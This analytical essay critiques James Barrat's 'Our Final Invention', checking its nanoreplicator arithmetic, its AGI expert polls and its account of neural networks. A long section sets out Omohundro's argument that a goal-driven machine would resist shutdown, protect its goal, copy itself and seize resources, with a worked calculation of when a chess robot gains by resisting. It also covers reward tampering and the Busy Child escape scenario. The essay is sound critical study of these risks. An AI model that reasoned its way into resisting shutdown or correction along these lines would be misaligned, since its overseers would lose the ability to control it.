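Later in the first chapter, the escaped machine persuades people to build nano assemblers, microscopic machines that can copy themselves from whatever is around them. Barrat writes that each round of copying takes a minute and a half, that there are more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, and that they outweigh the Earth near the end of two days.

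These figures cannot all be right. Starting from one replicator, 36 doublings give 2³⁶, or 68.7 billion, and take 54 minutes at a minute and a half each. Ten hours would allow 400 doublings, producing a 121-digit number of replicators, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The figure of 68 billion comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced many readers to nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the passage. Drexler imagines a replicator of about a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in a thousand seconds, "a bit over fifteen minutes". Ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, allows exactly 36 doublings. Barrat kept the ten hours and the 68 billion but shortened the copying time by a factor of eleven. He may have misplaced a decimal point, turning fifteen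 minutes into one and a half.

Barrat's figure of two days for the replicators to outweigh the Earth also fits Drexler's rate. A replicator of a billion atoms, if they are mostly carbon, would need about 138 doublings to reach that weight. This takes 38 hours at Drexler's thousand seconds per doubling, but less than three and a half hours at Barrat's speed. The mistake was not a common one that Barrat had inherited. In 1987 COMPUTE!, a magazine for home computer owners, retold the same example with copies about every fifteen minutes, which is close to Drexler's rate.

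The slip makes little difference to the danger, since machines that consumed the planet in two days would still be catastrophic. Barrat's more important omission is the replicators' need for materials and energy, which Drexler stresses. Drexler's replicator floats in a bottle of chemicals, and he notes that the bottle would have run dry long before the replicators reached such a mass. He meant to illustrate how doubling works. Barrat's replicators consume everything on the planet, and he does not ask whether ordinary rock could feed them or where they would get the energy at that speed. He does acknowledge that the process would involve a great deal of energy, since in his account the waste heat burns up the biosphere.

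### Omohundro's chess machine

Omohundro's theory explains why the Busy Child would try to escape. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) summarizes the argument he made at the first AGI conference, in Memphis, in March 2008. An earlier speaker on military robots had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro told the audience that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources.

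He defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether its makers used neural networks, rules, theorem provers or programs that evolve.

1. A sufficiently powerful system will consider changing its own software and hardware. A better algorithm helps it in everything it does afterwards, so the benefit is very large.
2. A careless change could alter its goal, and it would then work against its present goal for the rest of its existence. It will therefore study itself closely and state its goal clearly before it changes anything.
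3. Goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and draughts has to decide how much each is worth, and it can do this consistently with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number.
4. The system will protect this function from change, because a later version with different goals would not serve the present ones.
5. It will protect itself. A robot that has been turned off plays no chess.
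6. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Unless its goal includes the welfare of other people, it has no reason to mind whom it hurts in getting them.

The third step relies on a result from economics. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action *a* with the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *p* is the probability of an outcome *o* if the agent takes that action, and *U* is the number the agent gives to the outcome. Omohundro argued that an agent which does not behave this way can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose somebody prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They would keep driving round in a circle, paying for petrol and never ending up anywhere they liked better. Competitors exploit such weaknesses in people and animals, but only the ones they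 happen to find. A machine that could inspect its own design would look for all of them, and so it would come closer to the economist's ideal than any human does.

An invented example illustrates the fifth step. A chess robot expects to win *G* more games if it stays on and none if somebody turns it off. Resisting would take *c* games' worth of time and would succeed with probability *p*, so the robot will resist whenever *pG* is greater than *c*. If it expects 10,000 more wins, a 1 per cent chance of success is worth 100 games, and the robot will resist, without any fear of death or dislike of its owner, even if that takes ten games' worth of time.

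In the same sum, whether the robot gains by resisting shutdown depends on its goal. If its function counts only the game on the board, *G* is 1 and resisting is a waste of time. If the function values an orderly shutdown as much as winning, the robot gains nothing by preventing one. Both robots have consistent preferences. The result from economics requires that consistency, but it doesn't require an agent to want as much as possible of something for as long as possible. Omohundro's conclusions about survival and resources need that further assumption, and also that the goal stays fixed while the machine grows more capable.

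He did allow exceptions, in which a robot might change its goal if the goal referred to its own utility function, if storing the function took up too much memory, or if a visible commitment to revenge would deter an enemy. He credited the last exception to Carl Shulman. Shulman's later paper on the drives is a MIRI publication, according to EA Forum's *Basic AI drive*. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a very poor machine might sell changes to its goals for money. But a chess robot would normally resist an owner who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

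Omohundro also discussed how the robot could meet its goal without doing what its makers wanted. If they tell it to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it can increase the number and stop playing. He thought the remedy was to state the goal in terms of events in the world. This is sound but incomplete, because the makers would still need a reliable way to tell the machine which events they meant.

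Barrat follows the theory closely in his first chapter, but he writes that the machine will go to such lengths "once it is self-aware". Omohundro's argument required only a machine that could predict the effects of its actions, including actions on itself. A general reader who sees "self-aware" will probably picture a machine that becomes conscious and wants to live. Omohundro's talk also ended more hopefully than Barrat's chapter. He thought people could combine intelligence with human values and build systems that also had "wisdom".

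### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote about Barrat's book for The New Yorker, considered the drives its weak point. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat to Humans?*, Marcus (2013) took the danger seriously and said that Barrat was right to ask about it. But he called it a "glib presumption" that a robot clever enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. He said that machines such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had shown no sign of trying to acquire resources. The Oxford Martin School, founded with James Martin's money and home to Bostrom's institute, reprinted the article on its website.

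Deep Blue is poor evidence either way. Its program contained chess positions and legal moves but did not represent IBM, electricity or a power switch. Omohundro's argument applies to a machine that can foresee being turned off, so it does not predict that Deep Blue would resist. Marcus did show that nobody in 2013 could point to a machine with the drives. The theory rested entirely on reasoning about systems that did not exist, which Barrat obscures when he writes that scientists "do believe" AI will have its own drives.

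Marcus then answered himself, writing that machines' goals might change as they became cleverer, and that once they could reprogram themselves nobody could dismiss the risk of a struggle over resources. This worry is reasonable, but it differs from Omohundro's. In Omohundro's account the goal stays the same, and the machine turns to self-defence and theft as means to it. For example, a chess robot might begin to hoard computers while its only goal is still to play chess.

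*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, made a sharper version of the objection. It argues that a chess program searches only among possible chess moves, and its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let the program search further, but could never lead it to a plan that involved the power supply. This is correct for programs like Deep Blue. The post then considers the obvious reply, which is to ask about algorithms that search more of the world. The objection loses its force for those programs, because a power switch can be part of the problem they are solving. An AGI would have to search more widely than a chess program, so the remaining disagreement is about whether it would also pursue one fixed goal through all its plans.

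In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the theory to the statement that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try not to be turned off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood it, while audience members had stood up red in the face to argue. The statement is hard to dispute because it assumes the machine has a single goal. Other critics have accepted that machines would have goals but disputed a particular drive. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a machine would have reason to fear its improved successor, much as people have reason to fear the machine. Omohundro had seen this difficulty in 2008, when he called self-modification "very sensitive", but he expected machines to overcome it by being careful.

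### Yudkowsky on goals, and Bostrom on imagining the machine

If a machine will defend whatever goal it has, its makers need to choose the right one at the start. Yudkowsky called an AI with a safe and lasting goal "Friendly AI", and much of his writing explains why it would be hard to build. The makers of the Busy Child wait too long to add "friendliness", because the machine would not let them alter its code unless it was certain that the change would help with its existing goal. This scenario uses Omohundro's fourth step to support Yudkowsky's conclusion.

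In a 2008 essay for Bostrom's volume on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky discussed another researcher's suggestion that machines be trained to make people happy, with human smiles as the signal of success. He replied that a superintelligence might satisfy such a goal by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. While the machine was weak, pleasing people would have been the easiest way to get smiles, and its makers would have seen nothing wrong. He also wrote there that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. Barrat paraphrases this closely in his first chapter, writing that the machine need not hate us before it finds another purpose for our molecules.

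Yudkowsky also held that human values are complicated and that losing a small part of them could ruin the whole. For example, a machine that gave people everything they valued except novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. One can doubt, as Goertzel did, that values are this fragile, but the example shows why it would be risky to instruct a very powerful machine with a short list of good things.

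Barrat makes a simpler argument using Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people and then require it to obey orders and protect itself. He notes that the laws fail even in Asimov's stories. In "Runaround", a robot sent to fetch a poisonous element cannot both obey the order and protect itself, so it walks in circles until the engineers risk their lives to rescue it. The laws are also worded too vaguely to program. A robot told to put a little dimethylmercury in somebody's shampoo would recognize the order as murder only if it knew that dimethylmercury is a nerve poison.

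A superintelligence would know about dimethylmercury, and presumably also what its makers had meant by their instructions. The reviewer at the Bayesian Investor Blog thought that software able to take over the world might well be able to handle a difficult idea such as "what a human referee would count as winning". Yudkowsky answered that understanding what people want is different from having it as a goal. The machine might know that its makers would hate the tiny smiling faces and still have no reason to stop making them. The reviewer accepted that this was possible, but he wanted to know how each side imagined the goal being stored before the machine was intelligent enough to understand it. He found that both sides tended to assume the answer that suited them, and that Barrat did the same.

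Bostrom's contribution to the chapter is a passage from his 2003 paper, in which he also imagined a superintelligence that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. He warns that superintelligence would be "radically different" from other technologies and that attributing human motives to it is a rich source of mistakes. Barrat explains that such a machine would differ because it would make later inventions itself, and so set the pace of progress, and because it would have no humanlike psyche to produce humanlike motives.

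Barrat struggled to heed Bostrom's warning. A few pages before quoting it, he asks the reader to imagine waking in a prison guarded by mice and working out how to trick them with a recipe for cheese torte. He then admits that this sort of role-play misleads people. But soon after quoting Bostrom, he writes that the machine will seek "self-determination and freedom from humans", which sounds like a colony in revolt. The publisher goes further, promising "survival drives much like our own" in its description of the book. Omohundro's drives resemble human ones only in their results. A chess robot might resist being shut down just as a person afraid to die might resist being killed, but the robot's reason would be that it has 10,000 games to play.

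A second tension in the chapter is that Barrat says any behaviour people might suppose in a superintelligence is potentially as true as any other, but also says theorists can work out its drives. These claims conflict less than they seem to. A beginner who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can predict quite confidently that it will win, because everyone knows that winning is its goal. Similarly, one might be unable to guess a superintelligence's plan and still expect it to end up with the resources, but only if one knows what it is trying to achieve.

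### Six claims and fourteen works

Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, reviewed *Our Final Invention* when it came out and reduced its case to six claims:

1. An intelligence explosion will probably take place this century.
2. A superintelligent machine would be powerful enough to steer the future, and people could not confine it for long.
3. Intelligence does not make a machine benevolent.
4. Almost any final goal leads to the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources.
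5. Human values are complex.
6. They are also fragile, so that an error in one part could destroy nearly everything people care about.

He gave scholarly references for each claim, citing about fourteen works in all. Roughly ten were by people who worked at MIRI or Bostrom's institute or were closely associated with one of them. Yudkowsky had written three, Muehlhauser had written or co-written another three, and the others were by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala, and Joshua Fox with Carl Shulman. Sotala had the loosest tie, though Muehlhauser had asked him in 2012 to summarize the debate with Hanson. Without Sotala, the count would be nine.

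Three of the remaining four works came from people with some connection to the circle. Omohundro, who wrote the paper on the drives, belongs to it in the broader sense. Shane Legg wrote a thesis on machine superintelligence and went on to co-found DeepMind. The philosopher David Chalmers spoke about the intelligence explosion at the Singularity Summit before publishing a long analysis of it in 2010. The neuroscientists Raymond Dolan and Tali Sharot, whose book was about how people form preferences and make choices, had no obvious connection.

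The count is better evidence about the available literature than about Barrat. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, chose the references, and anyone who runs an institute will think first of its own papers. Five of the fourteen are dated 2013, too late for Barrat to have used them in published form. Still, Muehlhauser wanted to persuade sceptical readers to take the subject seriously, and a few more references from well-known outsiders would have helped. He probably cited so few because so few existed. For most of the six claims, a reader who followed the references would have found work by MIRI's researchers and their friends in Oxford, and would have had trouble finding a specialist who had checked the argument without already being interested in it.

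### Good's change of mind

Barrat's discovery in Blacksburg does not fit this pattern. Leslie Pendleton gave him the autobiography that Good wrote on receiving the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. It recorded a change that the people who quoted Good's 1965 paragraph had apparently not noticed. The society's standard biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, dates from 1995 and contains nothing about the change.

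Barrat's chapter is not always exact about Good's life. Barrat writes that Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, while the biography gives 1916 and Hut 8, and dates his work on the Perceptron for IBM a year or two earlier than Barrat does. But Barrat quotes the autobiography directly, and Pendleton's memory of the change is a second piece of evidence, though Barrat got both through her.

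Writing about himself in the third person, Good described the hopeful opening of his 1965 paper as "his words during the Cold War". He now feared extinction instead, because he thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," he added. After reading this, Barrat concluded that he and Good now agreed that the intelligence explosion would not end well.

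Good expected the same outcome as the circle Barrat had learned from, but he explained it differently. Yudkowsky and Omohundro thought the danger lay in the machine's goals, so their remedy was better design. Good thought that rival countries would go ahead regardless, and no theory of Friendly AI would fix that unless all of them used it. Vernor Vinge had also argued in 1993 that laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first. Barrat includes this view in the Busy Child chapter, where the captive machine offers one nation protection from another nation's AI, but the chapter spends far more time on how the machine might escape than on why the nations are racing.

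Good also reported having said that man would probably build the machine "in his own image". Barrat quotes this without comment, although it is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's warning that people would wrongly expect the machine to resemble them.

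## Polls of AGI conference attendees used as expert opinion

None of these arguments gives a date for the first AGI. Barrat looked for one in a poll he and Goertzel ran after the 2011 AGI conference, AGI-11. They e-mailed two questions to the participants, and 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. H+ Magazine, a transhumanist publication, printed the results, and *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) summarised them for AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI.

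The participants first chose a period in which AGI, "however I define it", would arrive:

| Answer | Published share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 42% | 26 |
| 2030–2049 | 25% | 15 |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 12 |
| After 2100 | 10% | 6 |
| Never | 2% | 1 |

The percentages come from Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why (2015), which took them from page 152 of Barrat's book. They add up to 99, although everyone answered the question. In a group of 60, the last four percentages must represent 15, 12, 6 and 1 people. That leaves 26 people, or 43 per cent, for "before 2030", so the 42 is probably a small error. In total, 53 of the 60 expected AGI before 2100.

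The participants then answered true or false to the statement that AGI would be "a net positive event for humankind". About 85 per cent, or 51 people, chose true. Most respondents were therefore far more hopeful than Barrat. H+ Magazine published the result, and Barrat sent AI Impacts the link when it later asked him about the survey.

The 85 per cent contradicts the book less than it seems to, because a true-or-false answer can't show how much risk a person sees. Someone who gave AGI a 70 per cent chance of going well and a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster could have ticked "true", as could someone who saw no danger. Many of the comments were complaints about the format, and some respondents asked for more options. Still, anyone who quotes the dates as expert opinion should also quote the 85 per cent, since the same 60 people gave both answers.

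### A mean date of 2045

In the 2017 interview *A conversation with James Barrat*, Barrat said he had polled "some AI makers" and that their mean date for AGI was 2045. He said a small number had answered 2100 and a smaller number never. Those answers match the bottom of the table, so he almost certainly meant the AGI-11 poll. But nobody could calculate a mean from the poll's answers, because "never" is not a year and "after 2100" has no upper limit.

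A rough check shows what the mean might have been. Leave out the person who answered "never", and place everyone else in the middle of the period they chose, with 2020 as the middle of "before 2030". If the six people who answered "after 2100" had the year *x* in mind on average, the mean is

(26 × 2020 + 15 × 2039.5 + 12 × 2074.5 + 6*x*) / 59.

This gives 2045 if *x* is about 2108, 2054 if *x* is 2200, and 2085 if *x* is 2500. Barrat's figure is therefore possible, but it depends on six people's dates, which he did not ask for.

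The median falls between 2030 and 2049, probably near 2035, so Barrat remembered the attendees as more cautious than they typically were. He may have confused their answers with Kurzweil's well-known date for superintelligence, 2045, or with the median from a poll that Goertzel had helped run two years earlier, which was also 2045.

### Who goes to an AGI conference

The organisers of AGI-11 announced that the meeting would "accelerate our progress toward our common goal". A researcher who thought the goal impossible, or centuries away, had little reason to go. Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that how people enter a sample is related to the answers they give.

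The effect can be large. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers expect AGI before 2030. If 7 per cent of those 100 attend an AGI conference but only 1 per cent of the other 900 do, the conference will have seven attendees who expect AGI before 2030 and nine who don't. A poll there would show 44 per cent expecting it by that date, almost exactly what Barrat and Goertzel found, although only 10 per cent of the 1,000 researchers do. These attendance rates are invented, but the AGI-11 results don't rule them out.

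The result is also doubtful because at least 140 registered people did not answer. The share of the whole conference expecting AGI before 2030 could be anywhere from 13 per cent, if none of them expected it, to 83 per cent, if all of them did.

Not everyone at the AGI Conference was an enthusiast. According to the programme, Peter Norvig of Google gave opening remarks after the banquet, and Omohundro and Carl Shulman, who both wrote about the dangers, gave talks. Nobody recorded which attendees answered the e-mail.

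Goertzel had already polled attendees at one of his conferences, AGI-09, which met in Washington in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported the answers of 21 attendees and called them "leading specialists" and "the experts". Seth Baum, who co-wrote the paper, later reviewed Barrat's book. Eleven of the 21 were academics, including six doctoral students, and one of the others was a patent attorney. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation well enough to seem human. The median date for a machine producing research worthy of a Nobel Prize was 2045.

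These respondents disagreed about danger far more than the 85 per cent at AGI-11 suggests. Goertzel and his co-authors asked how likely a machine able to pass the Turing test would be to harm humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. Four of the 21 put the chance above 60 per cent in all three cases.

There was good reason to ask the attendees, since they had thought about what AGI would require, while a specialist in, say, medical imaging might never have considered it. Most of them doubted that $100 billion a year in new funding would speed up progress much. Goertzel and colleagues took this as a sign of sincerity, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money. But sincere people can still be unusually hopeful about the project they have chosen. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* accepts that the attendees had expertise but warns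 that they were "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing.

The magazine article also mentions a less hopeful poll, taken in 2006 at AI@50, a meeting at Dartmouth College that drew many prominent AI researchers. The organisers asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41 per cent were "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent were "never". Goertzel and his co-authors nevertheless wrote that their own results agreed "in broad terms" with this poll, because all the polls had found significant numbers of informed people who expected AGI around the middle of the century, though at Dartmouth these were fewer than one in five. Part of the gap between the polls may come from the question, since simulating "every aspect" of human intelligence is a stricter test than passing for human in conversation.

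The poll gained academic standing when Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) published the full results in the journal *Technological Forecasting & Social Change*. Their abstract makes clear that the experts came from a conference on AGI, but the title, "How long until human-level AI? Results from an expert assessment", doesn't mention the conference.

Bostrom's institute polled attendees at its own conference in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 replies, from about 41 per cent of those present. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was later, at 2050. Many of the same people had been at AGI-09.

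### How far the AGI attendees differed from other researchers

Between November 2012 and May 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent the same questionnaire to four groups, which makes it possible to measure the selection effect. They asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). They avoided the term AGI because it would have associated the questionnaire with one camp.

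| Group | Replies | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by (median) | Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences, Oxford, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
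| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

The AGI attendees' dates were fairly close to those of the most-cited authors. The attendees gave even odds by 2040 and the most-cited authors by 2050, and their dates for 90 per cent odds were only five years apart. If the replies are representative, polling the leaders of the field would have given Barrat a date only about ten years later.

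The groups differed much more about what would happen after human-level AI. AGI attendees gave superintelligence within two years a 15 per cent chance, three times the most-cited authors' estimate, and they also thought an existential catastrophe three times as likely. Barrat relied most heavily on the circle for these subjects. But even the attendees thought a rapid takeoff unlikely, and the Busy Child scenario has one happening in two days. The most-cited authors' average of 8 per cent for catastrophe is still worrying.

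The AGI attendees were also hopeful, giving on average a 53 per cent chance to a good or extremely good outcome and 36 per cent to a bad or extremely bad one. If the AGI-11 audience had similar views, many of the 51 people who ticked "true" may still have been quite worried.

Most of the people invited did not reply, which weakens the comparison. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 philosophy conference, told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If others who dismissed the subject felt the same way, the answers are skewed towards early dates. Müller and Bostrom tested this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited list. Three then answered. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median, but two answers are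 too few to rule out a bias.

Pooling the groups also gave AGI attendees disproportionate weight. They made up 20 per cent of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who replied, and Müller and Bostrom counted every reply equally. As a result, the overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' median, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The paper reports each group's results, but its conclusion refers to what "the experts" think, and readers mostly remembered the combined numbers.

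The groups also disagreed about how to build such a machine. Forty-six per cent of the AGI attendees, but none of the most-cited authors, chose whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into software) as one of the approaches likely to contribute most. Among all respondents, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and about 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks.

### How attendees became "the experts"

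Urban's two-part essay on Wait But Why brought these numbers to a general audience. He says that Barrat polled people at "Ben Goertzel's annual AGI Conference", but not how few answered or why such a group might be unusual. He calls the results "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's, as if one poll confirmed the other, but the largest group in Müller and Bostrom's sample came from the same conference series a year later.

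He then dated superintelligence to 2060 by taking 2040 from the combined results and adding 20 years for the next step. He said openly that the 20 years was his own estimate, and it fits the combined answers reasonably well. But near the end of the essay he presents the date as a survey finding, writing that "the median expert put that moment at 2060". The same calculation for the most-cited authors gives 2080, because their date for the first step was 2050 and they gave superintelligence even odds of following within 30 years. Adding medians like this is crude, but the choice of experts changes the result by 20 years.

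To discuss whether AI will be good or bad for people, Urban uses Müller and Bostrom's averages, 52 per cent for a good outcome and 31 per cent for a bad one, rather than the 85 per cent from AGI-11. This was the better choice, because Müller and Bostrom's respondents could divide their answer between good and bad outcomes. But it also meant that Urban repeated Barrat's dates without reporting how optimistic the people who supplied them were.

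Sceptics could misread a poll too. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI, the main American association for AI, when superintelligence would arrive, and published the results under a headline saying that most experts did not see AI as much of a threat. But a person can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still think it dangerous. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Stuart Russell, the co-author of Norvig's textbook, was among those who answered "more than 25 years". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that experts were worried.

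Writers continued to call conference attendees "experts" after the books were published. In 2018 Goertzel's company SingularityNET and the Czech firm GoodAI polled a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Nearly 40 per cent of respondents expected AGI within five to ten years, and 2 per cent thought it would never come. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) attributed the forecast to "experts" in its headline and to "industry leaders" in the text. Martin Ford, by contrast, asked prominent AI researchers one at a time for a later book of interviews. In an extract published by O'Reilly, he reports that five refused to guess despite his best efforts, leaving 18 answers.

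Barrat had few better numbers to use in 2011. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, reviewed such surveys and found that most had polled either mainly people who were not AI scientists or mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI. Large polls of researchers who had published at the main machine-learning conferences came only after his book. Forecasts in 2026 still vary widely, but in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

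## What the book said about neural networks, and the researchers it did not interview

Many of the AGI researchers whom Barrat polled were working on methods that neural networks soon overtook. Barrat does discuss neural networks in his chapter on I. J. Good, who told a former pupil that he had thought them "as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". Barrat comments that Good was more right than he knew. He notes that by 2013 networks were recognising speech and handwriting, helping banks with credit decisions and controlling robots, and that engineers trained most of them on massive amounts of data. He expected them to play a large part in AGI, and that forecast has held up well.

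His explanation of how networks learn was out of date. He describes a rule that comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb's work of 1949, in which the connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. In symbols, the change in the strength *w* of the connection is

Δ*w* = *η* × *x* × *y*,

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the two units and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nothing in this rule depends on whether the network gave the right answer. The Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 learned by a different method, which had become popular in the 1980s. An algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates an error *E*, and moves every connection slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller:

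Δ*w* = −*η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*.

People choose which error the algorithm reduces, but not how the network reduces it. They end up with a long list of numbers, about 60 million in the Toronto network, and no one has written a goal anywhere in it. Barrat's Busy Child, by contrast, pursues goals that its makers programmed.

Barrat did see one danger specific to networks. He calls them "black box" systems because people can understand their inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. He concludes that nobody can ever predict their output, and that they can therefore "never be truly and verifiably 'safe.'"

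He overstates this. Anyone can find out how a finished network responds to a particular input by running it, but it is hard to know how it will respond to inputs nobody has tried. Even a tiny picture of 28 by 28 dots, each black or white, can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, so nobody can test them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove limits on a small network's output without testing every case, but these fall far short of a proof of safety, which would first require someone to define "safe" in terms of dots. With those corrections, the passage is one of the most far-sighted in the book.

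The passage does not connect the black box with the argument about goals, although Yudkowsky had done so in his 2008 essay for Bostrom's volume. He retold a story in which researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It passed their tests, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but real networks pick up accidental clues like this. A machine that has learned the wrong thing from its examples is a different problem from one that defends the goal its makers gave it, and Barrat's first chapter covers only the second.

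### The people he named instead

Six researchers played a large part in the rise of deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton led the Toronto group, Yann LeCun worked at New York University, and Yoshua Bengio worked in Montreal. Andrew Ng, of Stanford, helped start a neural network project at Google in 2011. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind. Barrat mentions none of them in his discussion of neural networks, and he does not use the term "deep learning" there.

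Barrat names three other people. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the Palm Pilot, had founded Numenta to reach AGI through pattern recognition. Dileep George, once Numenta's chief technology officer, now ran Vicarious. Stephen Grossberg, whom Barrat calls Steven, built a separate network to model each region of the cortex and was working out how to link them. All three based their designs on the anatomy of the brain. The Toronto network relied more on a very large set of labelled photographs and on fast graphics chips. Barrat had therefore picked the right family of methods, but the branch he followed did not become dominant.

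The list of organisations in Barrat's first chapter shows how much depended on whom he knew. It puts Goertzel's and Omohundro's small companies beside Google and the Pentagon's research agency, which gives a misleading idea of their size. Seven years after the book came out, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), co-founded by Seth Baum, who had reviewed the book, surveyed AGI projects. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Only DeepMind was connected to Barrat's list, through Google, which owned it by then. Size is a crude test, though, since neither of the Lausanne projects led to AGI.

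### Timing, access and choice

Barrat had a reasonable excuse for leaving out the Toronto result, which probably came too late for much of the book. He could still update MIRI's name a few months later, but that was much easier than rethinking a chapter.

Timing explains less about the other omissions. In June 2012 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that Ng and his colleagues at Google had connected 16,000 processors and trained a network on still pictures from YouTube. Part of the network came to respond to cats without any labels identifying them. Barrat was interested in Google's plans for AI, and this newspaper story was about them.

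It was hard to know then how far such work would go. In 2011 a researcher commenting on LessWrong proposed a milestone for AI: a program that could generate Manhattan street scenes realistic enough to fool people. He thought a direct search could eventually reach the goal but wrote that it "now seems impossibly distant". Image generators reached it about a decade later.

In *A conversation with James Barrat* in 2017, Barrat said that he and, he thought, "everyone thinking and reading about AI" had been surprised by how quickly deep learning came to dominate and by how useful it was. While Barrat was writing the book, he said, Goertzel had spoken of the need for a technical breakthrough, and "Deep Learning seems to be it."

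At least one researcher, Legg, foresaw the direction AI would take, though his timing was a little early. On the last day of 2011, he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and he expected the machine to learn nearly all of these abilities rather than have them programmed in. By the end of 2019, separate networks had learned rudimentary versions of each, and in 2022 DeepMind's Gato combined several in one network. Barrat relied instead on Goertzel, who knew that something was missing but looked for it mainly elsewhere.

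The explanation most favourable to Barrat is that he could not get access to these researchers. DeepMind said little in public, and in 2017 he remarked that many AI companies work in secret to protect their intellectual property. But he did not mention any of the six refusing to see him. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were university professors, who are usually easier to reach than staff at a secretive company. Barrat also had a possible route to DeepMind through Michael Vassar, whom he visited at home. Vassar was running the institute that organised the Singularity Summit in 2010, when Hassabis and Legg both spoke there. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the neural network pioneer, had helped to edit the proceedings of the AGI conference whose participants Barrat polled.

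Later books included such interviews, though this does not show that they were possible in 2011. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) talked at length with five of the six researchers (all but Legg) and with Bostrom and Kurzweil. But by then the five were famous, newspapers regularly carried warnings about superintelligence, and Ford was offering the researchers a chance to respond.

The remaining explanation, Barrat's choice of whom to interview, probably accounts for most of the gap. He was looking for people who said they were building AGI, and in 2010 a professor who trained networks to read handwritten digits did not usually describe the work that way. Barrat says in his introduction that he also spoke to scientists who worked on robotics, internet search, data mining, and voice and face recognition, some of whom very likely used neural networks. But he relied on the AGI researchers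 and the theorists for his account of what a superintelligent machine would be like. That was a sensible way to find people with opinions about AGI, but it was unlikely to show him which method would lead to it.

### Norvig's denial and the purchase of DeepMind

Google is on Barrat's list even though Peter Norvig, its director of research, denied that the company had a project to build AGI. The evidence that it had one was circumstantial. Goertzel (2007) explained in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* why people suspected the company: it had a lot of money and computers, it had hired many people with doctorates in AI, and its leaders liked to talk enthusiastically about AI's future. By the time Barrat's book came out, Google had also hosted an AGI conference and hired Kurzweil.

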